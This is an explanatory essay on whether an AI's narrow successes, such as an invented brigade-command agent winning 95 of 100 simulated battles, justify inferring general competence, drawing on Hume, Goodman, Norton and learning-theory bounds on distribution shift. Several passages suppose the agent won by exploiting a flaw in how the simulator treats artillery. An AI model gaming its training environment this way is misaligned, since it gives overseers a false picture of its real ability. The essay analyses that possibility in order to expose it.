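# Inductive inference from narrow AI successes to general competence

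## What is inferred when a narrow success is taken as a sign of general competence?

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor who has seen a drug lower blood pressure in two hundred patients expects it to do the same in the next one. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so even excellent evidence makes it only probable, and the drug may still fail in the next patient.

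People also reason this way about artificial intelligence (AI). A program beats the best human Go players, wins a simulated dogfight, or passes a bar exam, and observers conclude that it, or something built the same way, would do well in broader, less defined work such as running a business or advising a general. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes strategists who have watched AI improve at limited tasks and now want to apply it to many more. Such a conclusion is sometimes sound, depending on what carries over from the observed success to the expected one, but the people who draw it seldom specify what that is.

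### Narrow tasks, open-ended decisions and command

A narrow task is one whose rules, available information and measure of success are fixed before the work begins. Playing Go and predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence are both narrow tasks, though both are hard.

General competence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including ones nobody specified in advance. It comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify AI systems, contrasts a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, which sorts systems into narrow and general, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's later proposal of five levels. A system at their fourth level handles most domains of human thought, and one at the fifth handles all of them.

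Even a scale of levels can hide how uneven a system is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so its mathematics score alone was a poor guide to its memory.

In an open-ended decision, nobody has fixed the options, rules, information or measure of success beforehand. Unlike a chess player, a commander may have to decide whether the objective, such as taking a hill, is worth pursuing. Pfaff (2026) observes in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that operators cannot know in advance whether a plan made by AI will work. The measure of success can stay unsettled even afterwards, because a plan that fails may still have been the best one available,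 and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation.

Military command consists largely of such decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of command and control (C2) as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces. In other words, the commander decides what forces will do and directs them as they do it. A command function is any part of that work, such as planning an attack or dividing the artillery among units. A state confers authority on an officer. A program's victories cannot supply that authority, but they might show competence at the work.

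### How the systems learn and how people test them

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the network makes a mistake, until the network does well on the examples it sees. Because it can do this by memorising them, developers keep other examples out of training and use them as a test set for the finished network.

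Game-playing systems usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. In self-play, the system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The program AlphaZero learned this way, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

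Developers train a large language model to predict how text continues, using enormous quantities of writing, and then train it further to make it useful. People use the resulting model for many tasks, from summarising to programming. Large language models are the best-known kind of general-purpose model, meaning a model trained on broad data and used for many purposes.

All these systems may face distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which people trained or tested a system and the cases it meets in use. Even a slight shift can matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by imitating the way the original pictures were collected, and models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it. Recht's team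 attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how the two sets were collected.

### An invented case: 95 wins in 100

Suppose an army builds an agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) to plan and direct attacks by a brigade of a few thousand soldiers. The agent learns by self-play in a simulator. The army then tests it on 100 battles that it did not meet in training, drawn at random from the scenarios the simulator can generate. In each battle, the agent commands the attackers and experienced staff officers command the defenders. The agent wins 95 of the battles, where a win means that its troops hold the objective by nightfall with losses below a set limit.

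Should it plan a real attack?

Without the military detail, the reasoning behind a yes runs as follows:

1. The system succeeded at the source task.
2. The source task and the target task are alike in what matters for success.
3. The success came from abilities that the target task also needs.
4. So the system will probably succeed at the target task.

Someone observes success on a source task, here the simulated battles, and infers success on a target task, here the real attack. This is an argument from analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has a further feature, therefore T has that feature or something similar. According to the entry, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for which arguments of this form are valid.

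Counting similarities is not enough to justify an inference by analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the earth does, and that several have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they had living inhabitants too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin had listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed that lightning would also share a thirteenth, an attraction to metal points, and called for an experiment to test this. Both men had several similarities to support their inference, but Franklin turned out to be right, while nobody has found Reid's inhabitants. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that the known similarities must be causally connected to the inferred feature. That requirement is probably too strict, since Franklin knew of no such connection, but a causal connection is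 the right thing to look for.

Premise 2, that the tasks are alike in what matters, therefore depends mostly on whether the same factors decide simulated and real battles. Real maps and the army's own unit names in the simulator would add little support. If exhaustion and misread orders decide real attacks and the simulator leaves them out, the premise fails however good the maps are.

Premise 3 is harder to check because it concerns why the agent won. The agent may have anticipated where the defenders would place their reserves, which a real attack also calls for. Or the simulator may make artillery too deadly against troops in trenches, and the agent discovered that a long enough bombardment wins nearly any battle. Either explanation fits 95 wins in 100. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the same point about tests of legal skill. The same correct answers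 fit both "general legal reasoning" and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources", but these descriptions lead to different predictions about a real research request. Changing how the simulator treats artillery might help distinguish the two explanations of the agent's wins, but running another thousand battles in the same simulator would not, since both predict more wins there.

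The five defeats are just as ambiguous. *Just aware enough* (2026), on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, notes that a system can succeed without a competence and that constraints can hide a competence it has. If an agent lost because the simulator gave it too little time to issue orders, the defeat does not show that it plans badly.

The conclusion also uses "succeed" in a different sense from premise 1, where it means holding an objective by nightfall within a loss limit. In a real war, the attack might meet that standard and still be a mistake because it drew troops away from somewhere that needed them more. The argument can look sound only because "succeed" is used both for meeting the standard and for helping the war effort.

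### How far the step reaches, and what takes it

"It won, so it can do this" can mean several different things. "This" may refer to new cases of the same task, a related task, or open-ended decisions. "It" may refer to the trained system, meaning one finished model, or to the method that produced that model and can produce others.

| Reach | Claim about the trained system | Claim about the method |
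|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same task | This agent will win most further battles in this simulator | A fresh run of training in this simulator would produce an equally good agent |
| A related task | This agent can also command the defence | The same recipe, applied to defence, would produce a good defender |
| Open-ended decisions | This agent can plan a real attack | The recipe can produce an agent that plans real attacks |

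The 95 wins support the claim about new cases well, because the test battles were drawn at random from the population in question and the agent had not seen them before. Exactly how well is a statistical question. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions for this short step: the test cases played no part in building the model, they were drawn independently from a single source, and there were enough of them.

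Each longer step adds conditions to those. Extending a score to related tests requires evidence that performance holds up when the problem and the data change. Moving from a test to the task in the ordinary sense, as from ImageNet to recognising images, requires that the test capture the essentials of the task and that its scoring reflect what doing the task well means. Deciding to use the system requires still more, including a rule for acting on the score that reflects what is useful. Reynolds therefore refuses to call any result extendable in the abstract. The same score can strongly support a forecast about more questions from the same template but barely support one about open-ended professional work, so anyone making such a claim has to specify both the result they start from and the conclusion they draw.

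Rankings can hold up better than scores when the test changes. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the models' scores fell but their order stayed the same. By analogy, the 95 percent might not hold in a different simulator, even if the agent still beat its rivals there. That ranking could help an army choose between two agents, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to use one at all.

It is easy to confuse a system with the method used to train it because one name often covers both. AlphaZero, the method, learned three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's record is good evidence that the method works on board games with known rules, but no evidence that any one of its trained networks could do a second task.

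Moving from the agent to the method leaves the brigade with the same difficulty. Nobody can stage a million real attacks for an agent to learn from, so preparing one for a real attack through self-play would again require a simulator, and it would still be an open question whether simulated battles resemble real ones in what matters.

### Two inductions that people confuse

The agent itself performs a second induction, from particular examples to a general pattern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as "in essence, automated induction". The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the assumption behind it the inductive learning hypothesis, which *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) quotes. The hypothesis is roughly that a rule that fits a large enough set of training examples will also fit examples the system has not seen.

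In the numbered argument above, by contrast, a person reasons about the system from its record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on how developers argue that a system is safe, gives a typical example. A developer infers that a new version of a language model is safe because earlier versions have run safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety tests. The argument does not refer to how the model itself learns. How much confidence it deserves depends on how well the tests represent the conditions of use.

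A system's induction from data and an observer's induction about the system can each occur without the other. A spectator who sees a chess program win fifty games and bets that it will win the next is reasoning inductively, even if programmers wrote every rule by hand and the program learned nothing from data. Conversely, an engineer may be able to deduce, by mathematical proof, that a trained controller never exceeds a certain speed, even though the controller learned by induction.

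The confusion matters because a well-known argument against AI in command is about the machine's own induction. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that war demands abduction, reasoning from incomplete clues to a hypothesis that would explain them, and that machine learning works by induction and cannot substitute for it. If they are right, premise 3 fails for the brigade agent, because a real attack needs an ability the agent lacks. Even if they are wrong, the 95 wins may not carry over to a real attack, because the agent could reason in every way a general does and still have won by exploiting the simulator's artillery.

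The two inductions do share a weakness, because both rely on unobserved cases resembling observed ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption without circularity. A learning algorithm can get from examples to a rule only because it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) examines what could justify trusting that preference. The person who infers from the 95 wins that the agent would succeed in a real attack also prefers to treat simulated and real battles as the same kind of thing. A single distribution shift can make both inductions fail. If real trenches protect troops better than simulated ones, for example, the agent's bombardment fails and so does the forecast that it would succeed.

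## What did Hume and later philosophers show about such inferences?

Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). People can see a loaf's colour and feel its weight, but they cannot see the "secret powers", as Hume called them, that make it nourishing. They infer that loaves that look like this will nourish them because such loaves have done so before. Hume considered these two quite different claims and asked what argument connects them.

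### The argument, step by step

Hume had already given a longer version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and scholars still dispute the details. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a reconstruction that runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who reasons from past loaves to the next one assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.
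2. An argument for the principle must be either demonstrative or probable. Demonstrative reasoning works from ideas alone, as geometry does, and nobody can deny its conclusions without contradiction. Probable reasoning draws on experience.
3. No demonstrative argument supports the principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire.
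4. No probable argument supports it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.
5. So no argument supports the principle, and none joins the past loaves to the next one.

Most people's first objection to step 4 is itself an induction. They argue that induction will work tomorrow because it has worked for centuries, which assumes the very principle in dispute. Some philosophers accept this circularity as harmless, on the grounds that a form of reasoning this basic can only be checked by using it. But a foolish rule can pass the same check. Henderson describes a "counterinductive" rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Its predictions have mostly failed, so applying the rule to its own record leads to the conclusion that they should now start to succeed.

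In the *Treatise*, Hume also considered the reply that bread nourished people because it has a power to nourish, and that whatever has that power will nourish again. People now make nearly the same argument about AI. In the case of the invented brigade agent, which won 95 of 100 simulated battles, the argument is that it won because it has strategic ability, and that this ability will bring further wins. Hume granted the power for the sake of argument. Past meals then show at most that those particular loaves had it at the time, and someone who credits the next loaf with it is still relying on its appearance. The agent is a slightly better case than the loaf, since engineers can confirm that nobody has altered its program since the test. But they cannot confirm this way that the program will have the same effect on a real battlefield. Until someone explains what the ability consists in, calling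 it "strategic ability" adds no information beyond the record of wins.

### An argument against every induction

A critic of AI in command might conclude too quickly that the inference from simulated battles to real ones is bad because Hume showed that nobody can justify it.

Hume's argument cannot show that inferring an AI agent's general competence from narrow successes is worse than any other inductive inference, because it counts equally against all of them. It applies just as much to the expectation that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing. An army that promotes a colonel because of his performance in peacetime exercises assumes that war will resemble the exercises in some important way, and Hume's argument leaves that assumption with no better support than the similar one about the agent. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory are just as general. According to them, no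 learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Hume did not want anyone to give up induction. He thought that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that habit leads people to trust it where reasoning cannot. Don Garrett and David Owen, two Hume scholars whom Henderson discusses, read his argument as a psychological claim about which mental process produces inductive expectations, not about whether they are justified. Most readers have taken it as a sceptical argument that they are not justified.

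P. F. Strawson thought the sceptical question was confused. He argued that people can use the law to judge whether a particular act is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal. Similarly, they can ask whether a particular induction meets the usual standards, such as many favourable cases observed in varied conditions, but not whether the standards themselves are reasonable. Laurence BonJour objected that meeting these standards gives no reason to think a conclusion is likely to be true. His objection has force against Strawson's answer to Hume, but for somebody deciding about the brigade agent, Strawson was right to focus on the particular induction and its faults.

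The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, since replaced by Henderson's entry, treats the question of what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones as separate from Hume's problem. It finds "no rewarding general answer", only partial ones.

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that an experiment loses force as the new case resembles the old ones less, though it keeps some force while any resemblance remains. Resemblance can also mislead. Eggs look very alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Most causes come mixed with circumstances that play no part in the effect, and when these are numerous and striking, they lead people to imagine the usual effect even when the real cause is absent. Hume's example was a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles at the drop although he knows the iron will hold. Something similar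 may happen to an officer who watches the brigade agent win on real maps against real colleagues. The setting looks like command, so the result feels like evidence about command. Hume recommended further experiments to separate the superfluous circumstances from the essential ones, but he admitted that this was extremely difficult to do.

### Goodman's riddle

In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed that even "resemblance" does not settle what to expect. Call an object grue if it is green and first observed before 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes from "green" will expect an emerald dug up in 2041 to be green, while someone who generalizes from "grue" will expect it to be blue. The evidence and the form of the inference are the same in both cases. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that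 people can reasonably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and asked why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

The riddle comes up whenever somebody describes what a winning program is good at. Suppose a program has beaten every professional Go player it has met. We could describe it as "good at Go", "good at games with fixed rules" or "good at strategy", and all three descriptions lead to the same prediction about its next game of Go. But "good at Go" gives no reason to expect anything of the program at chess, while "good at games with fixed rules" does. Only "good at strategy" gives a reason to expect sound advice about a military campaign. More wins at Go will never settle which description is right, because all three fit every such win equally well.

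Evidence from other tasks can rule out some descriptions of what a system is good at. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go well, so "good at games with fixed rules" is false of that network, though it reasonably describes the training method. Whether either is "good at strategy" remains open, because none of this evidence concerns tasks without fixed rules.

Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was that people should prefer the descriptions they have often projected in the past. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) argues that this fails as an answer to the riddle. Entrenchment would be an awkward guide to AI in any case. People have often used the description "good at strategy", but they have applied it to other people, so any reason to trust it comes from those cases.

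The description "wins in this simulator and loses elsewhere" also fits all the brigade agent's victories, and it looks as contrived as "grue". Nobody knows of anything that would turn emeralds blue in 2040, but ordinary training can produce an agent that wins only in its simulator. The brigade agent's training rewarded it for winning there by any means that worked, including exploiting any error in how the simulator treats artillery, so the description is a serious possibility. Anyone auditing a test score for projectibility needs facts about how the agent learned, which the wording of a description will not reveal.

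### Norton's material theory

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, turned this into a general account. He compared inferring that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists accept the conclusion about bismuth and would reject the one about wax. John Stuart Mill thought that whoever could explain such differences "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

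Norton's explanation is that samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The fact about elements justifies the inference about bismuth, and no such fact exists for wax. Norton sums up his view in the slogan "All induction is local." He holds that every sound induction depends on a fact of this sort, which he calls its material postulate, and that each such fact holds only in a limited domain.

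On this view, the brigade agent's 95 wins justify expecting it to win its next simulated battle, because the same software generates the scenarios, the agent has not changed, and the opponents come from the same pool of officers. The army can check each of these facts.

Inferring that the agent would plan a real attack well requires different facts. The simulator's rates of loss and movement would have to match those of real combat, at least wherever the agent's plans depend on them. Reports would have to reach the agent about as complete and as prompt as they were in the test. The enemy would have to behave more or less within the range of what the defending officers tried, and the higher command would have to actually want the objective held by nightfall. The inference could instead rest on a fact about agents, that those which win in simulators of this kind have generally gone on to plan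 real attacks well. This would be the counterpart of the chemists' fact about elements, but establishing it would require a record of many such agents in real operations.

The term "AI" is more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it covers systems built by different methods and trained on different data. One system's success is therefore weak evidence about another. Norton notes that before Lavoisier's work in the late eighteenth century, chemists found it hard to know which properties all samples of a substance would share, and that learning which substances were elements greatly improved their inductions. AI research may be closer to chemistry before Lavoisier. One model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which suggests that researchers cannot yet assume which abilities occur together.

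Could probability theory do the work without such facts? Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

Suppose an officer thinks the probability that the agent would plan real attacks well is 0.2. The agent then wins at least 95 of 100 simulated battles, which the officer thinks a good planner would do with probability 0.9. If a poor planner of real attacks would win that often with probability 0.05, the result raises the officer's 0.2 to about 0.82. If a poor planner could do so with probability 0.6, by exploiting the simulated artillery, the result raises it only to about 0.27. Both calculations use Bayes's theorem, and they differ only in the officer's judgment about the simulator. Norton makes the same point with swans. No one can use the theorem to work out whether a white swan supports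 "all swans are white" until they judge how likely a white swan would be if the claim were false. In his later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he adds that probabilistic accounts do not escape Hume's difficulty, since they too need a justification.

Norton may not escape Hume's problem, because each licensing fact rests on earlier inductions, which had licensing facts of their own, and so on back. He replies that tracing such chains is ordinary science, and he leaves open where they end. Henderson reports doubts about whether Norton's theory can do without general rules of inference. Whether or not his theory succeeds, once people have named the fact on which an induction depends, they can investigate it, for instance by comparing the simulator's casualties under bombardment with records of real bombardments. Naming the fact can also expose a false sense of safety.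 If the army simply assumes that the simulator is faithful, the inference to a real attack seems nearly free of risk, but only because the army already took the risk when it made that assumption.

### Which class of past cases?

A further difficulty is that a single case can belong to several classes with different frequencies. Hume gave the example of finding, by long observation, that only nineteen of every twenty ships return from sea, which is also the brigade agent's success rate. He would then expect nineteen of the next twenty ships to return. But suppose the voyages he observed were short summer crossings and the next ship leaves for Greenland in November. It belongs both to the ships leaving this port, of which 95 percent return, and to the winter voyages to Greenland, of which perhaps far fewer do.

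Henderson describes the proportional syllogism, in which the probability that a thing has some property equals the share of its class that has it. If 90 percent of rabbits are white, the next rabbit has a 90 percent probability of being white. But everything belongs to many classes, and the share with the property can differ between them. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. Even defenders of the syllogism agree that nobody should apply it when they have reason to think the case comes from an unusual part of the population.

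A real attack planned by the agent can be classed as a battle that this agent planned, a real attack by a brigade, or the first use in war of a system previously used only in simulation. Suppose that success rates in these classes were 95, 60 and 30 percent. All three figures could be correct, yet they would lead to opposite decisions. A common recommendation is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the narrowest relevant class here, real attacks that this agent planned, has no members. Somebody therefore has to choose a wider class, and the choice depends on what they think decides the outcome. Someone who thinks the planning matters most will use the agent's own record, while someone who thinks battles depend on exhaustion, confusion and luck will use the record of real attacks. An advocate who quotes the 95 percent figure has chosen the agent's own record, perhaps without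 noticing.

### Two replies to Hume

In 1938, Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification for induction. He compared induction to an operation that a doctor does not know will help a patient, but knows is the only thing that could.

Reichenbach defended the straight rule. Someone who follows it and has seen an event occur m times in n trials supposes that its frequency will stay close to m/n as the trials continue. Reichenbach's goal was to find the limit of that frequency, a number p such that, for any margin however small, m/n eventually stays within that margin of p. If p exists, anyone who keeps applying the straight rule must get as close to it as they like, by the definition of a limit. No method could find p if it did not exist. This argument does not assume that nature is uniform.

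The guarantee is weak, however, because it doesn't specify when the estimate will become good, and it also holds for countless other rules. One such rule estimates m/n minus 50/n. After the agent's 95 wins in 100 battles, the straight rule gives 0.95 and this rule gives 0.45. After a million battles, they differ by only 0.00005. The difference shrinks toward zero, so both rules approach the same limit and Reichenbach's argument supports both. He preferred the straight rule partly because it is simpler to use, but that gives an army little reason to rely on it when it has to act after 100 battles.

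The straight rule's estimate also depends on which series the trials belong to. The 95 wins come from simulated battles, so the rule estimates how often the agent will win further simulated battles. Real attacks that the agent planned form a different series, in which n is still zero, so the rule gives no estimate for them. Combining the two series would not fix this, because the combined frequency would depend mainly on how many simulated battles someone had chosen to run.

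Reichenbach also compared the inductive reasoner to a man fishing in unexplored waters, who may as well cast his net because he is certain to catch nothing otherwise. Marc Lange, whom Henderson cites, points out that this assumes the man loses nothing by trying. An army that gives the agent command of a real brigade to start a series of trials loses lives in the early ones.

Gerhard Schurz has developed Reichenbach's idea by applying induction to prediction methods instead of directly to events. In meta-induction, a forecaster tracks the success rate of every available method and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts. Each method's weight is the amount by which its success rate so far exceeds the forecaster's own, and a method that has done no better gets no weight. Suppose the forecaster's rate is 0.7 and three methods have rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights are 0.2, 0.1 and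 0. If the first method gives an attack a 50 percent chance and the second gives it 80 percent, the forecaster predicts 60 percent.

Schurz draws on mathematical results showing that, with finitely many methods, the forecaster's success rate approaches that of the best method in the long run, whatever happens in the world. The results also limit how far behind the forecaster can fall in the short run. If a real clairvoyant appeared, the forecaster would soon copy the clairvoyant. This guarantee is better than Reichenbach's and does not assume that the future resembles the past. Schurz then argues that people are justified in using ordinary induction because it has been the most successful method so far.

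Critics have concentrated on that second step. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objected that transferring the justification from meta-induction to ordinary induction requires an untenable assumption. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replied that a weaker assumption is enough. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raised two more problems for the claim that meta-induction selects ordinary induction in the actual world.

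Whichever side is right in that dispute, a forecaster can set the weights only by comparing past predictions with what happened, and the agent has not yet made a real attack. The forecaster could instead give more weight to the methods that best predicted the simulated battles. But this assumes that success at predicting simulated battles carries over to real ones, which is the same inference applied to forecasting methods instead of the agent.

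Without sending anyone into battle, an army could apply meta-induction to the method of predicting a system's performance in use from its performance in tests, by scoring such predictions for earlier systems where both the test result and the later outcome are known. If the predictions had usually come true, that would be a reason to give the agent's 95 wins some weight. How much weight would depend on which of those earlier systems and tasks belong in the same class as a brigade attack.

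## What does learning theory guarantee outside the test conditions?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on some examples carries over to others. It gives a precise answer about how well the brigade agent's 95 wins predict its results in further battles in the same simulator. The theorems for predicting the agent's performance in a real attack include a quantity that nobody can estimate without results from real attacks.

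### More battles of the same kind

The basic result is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent test cases from one fixed distribution, and give each a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat. Then for any margin ε,

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The true rate is the share of battles the agent would win if the army kept drawing new ones from the simulator forever. With 100 battles, the right-hand side falls to 5 percent when ε is about 0.136. The army can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within about 14 percentage points of the observed win rate of 95 percent, and so above 81 percent.

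Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide interval because it allows for any scores between 0 and 1. When each battle is simply won or lost, an exact calculation gives a narrower 95 percent interval, from about 89 to 98 percent. An agent with a true win rate below 88.7 percent would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of winning 95 or more battles in 100, and one with a true rate above 98.4 percent would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of winning 95 or fewer. The "95 percent" means that, in the long run, at least 95 percent of the intervals computed this way contain the true rate.

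The assumptions behind both calculations concern only the test, not how the agent works, so the interval is the same however the agent won.

Independence means that, for an agent with a given true rate, the result of one battle gives no information about the result of another. If the simulator had generated only ten scenarios, and each had come out the same way all ten times the army ran it, the 100 battles would provide no more evidence than ten, and Hoeffding's margin would be 43 points instead of 14.

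A fixed distribution means that terrain, weather and opponents occur with the same frequencies during the test and after it. If the defending officers study their 95 defeats and change their tactics, the next battle comes from a different distribution, even though the simulator is the same.

The army must also choose the agent before the test. If it tested 20 agents on 100 battles each and reported only the best result, that result would probably be due partly to luck. A margin of 18 points holds for all 20 agents at once. For a million agents, the margin is 30 points.

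### When a fifth of real situations are missing

Suppose that a fifth of the situations in real attacks never arise in the simulator, perhaps because its programmers left out civilians and surrender. Suppose also, generously, that the other four fifths are exactly like the simulated battles. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the familiar situations and a share q of the missing ones, its overall success rate is

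0.8p + 0.2q

The test puts p between about 0.887 and 0.984, but q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent.

More simulation barely helps. Even if the army ran enough battles to know that p is exactly 0.95, the overall rate could be anywhere from 76 to 96 percent, because the simulator leaves out a fifth of the situations. The army would also need evidence from outside the simulator that the missing share is a fifth and not a half.

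### Kinds of distribution shift

Situations missing from the test are an extreme case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. Reweighting the test results can correct for milder shifts, but only for kinds of situation that the test included. Suppose the agent wins 98 percent of simulated battles in open country and 80 percent in towns, and a sixth of the simulated battles take place in towns. Its overall win rate is then 95 percent. If half of real attacks take place in towns, the army can reweight the two figures and expect a win rate of 89 percent.

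In label shift, some outcomes become more or less frequent, but each outcome still produces the same signs. For example, the agent might use a detector to search drone pictures of woods for hidden tanks. The detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of the woods that hide tanks and for 5 percent of those that don't. If half the woods in the simulator hide tanks, 95 percent of the alarms are correct. If only 2 percent of real woods hide tanks, about 28 percent of the alarms are correct, even though the detector's alarm rates for woods with and without tanks are the same as before.

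Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous, so in the training pictures ink was a good sign of cancer. In use, the network would help to make that judgment before anyone had drawn the marks. If the simulator makes artillery too deadly, that is also a concept shift. Reweighting the simulated battles could not correct this, because all of them would have the wrong result.

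An opponent can also shift the conditions deliberately. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average over cases that nobody chose in order to defeat the agent. An opponent who worked out what led to the agent's five defeats could try to recreate those conditions every time, much as human players later did against superhuman Go programs. The agent's win rate could then approach zero even if the agent stayed the same.

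In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described how to construct, for any predictor that a computer can run, a series of zeros and ones that it predicts badly. Each digit in the series is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor therefore never gives the digit that comes up more than a 50 percent chance, even though another program could predict the series perfectly. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses this argument to prove that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable series. An enemy with a copy of the agent's software could use the same method against its forecasts of enemy movements, by running the software and choosing the movements it rates least likely.

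### A bound on error in the new setting

How much can error grow when the setting changes? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound for yes-or-no classification. It does not apply directly to a whole plan of attack, but it would apply to a part of the agent that judges from pictures whether the enemy occupies a village. Apart from a correction for sample size, the bound is

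target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of simulated villages that the classifier gets wrong, and the target error is the share of real ones.

The term ½d measures the distance between the two settings. Any two rules that the classifier might have learned disagree about some share of simulated villages and some share of real ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair of rules. Researchers can estimate it from pictures of both settings without knowing which villages the enemy occupied. In practice, they train a second classifier to tell simulated pictures from real ones, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their estimate of this kind can understate the distance, and that computing a safe upper limit is intractable for the classifiers they used.

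The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single available rule achieves on simulated and real villages. If smoke from chimneys indicates troops in the simulator but only villagers in reality, a rule that relies on smoke will fail in one setting or the other. If every available rule has a problem like this, λ is large.

The proof is short. Call the best joint rule h*.

1. The classifier's error on real villages is at most the error of h* there plus the share of real villages on which the two disagree.
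2. That share is at most ½d greater than the share of simulated villages on which they disagree.
3. They can disagree about a simulated village only if one of them is wrong about it, so that share is at most the sum of their errors in the simulator.

Adding these up gives the classifier's source error, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Suppose the source error is 5 percent and ½d is 10 percent. If λ is 4 percent, the classifier gets at most 19 percent of real villages wrong. If λ is 50 percent, the bound is 65 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. The army's simulated results and unlabelled pictures could be the same in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in without knowing which real villages the enemy occupied. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

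They tested their theory on product reviews, training classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They treated λ as negligible, which is plausible because people praise books and clothes in similar words. As the theory predicts, classifiers made more errors on products more distant from those they had learned from. But when classifiers learned from reviews of books or DVDs and then judged reviews of clothing, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than guessing would produce. The bound was more useful for choosing which reviews to learn from than for predicting how many errors to expect.

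Later work has tightened the bound without removing λ. Stavropoulos (2026) showed in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a different training objective eliminates source error from the bound, leaving λ, a distance term and a small remainder. He notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

A learner could instead refuse to make predictions when the new setting looks too different. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives source cases with answers and target cases without them, and may reject the target if it detects a shift. If it accepts, its error must be low relative to λ. An army might want its agent to work this way, handing control back to officers whenever the reports looked unfamiliar. But the learner compares only inputs, so if real trenches look the same in every report as simulated ones but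 protect their occupants better, it will accept them, and λ will be large.

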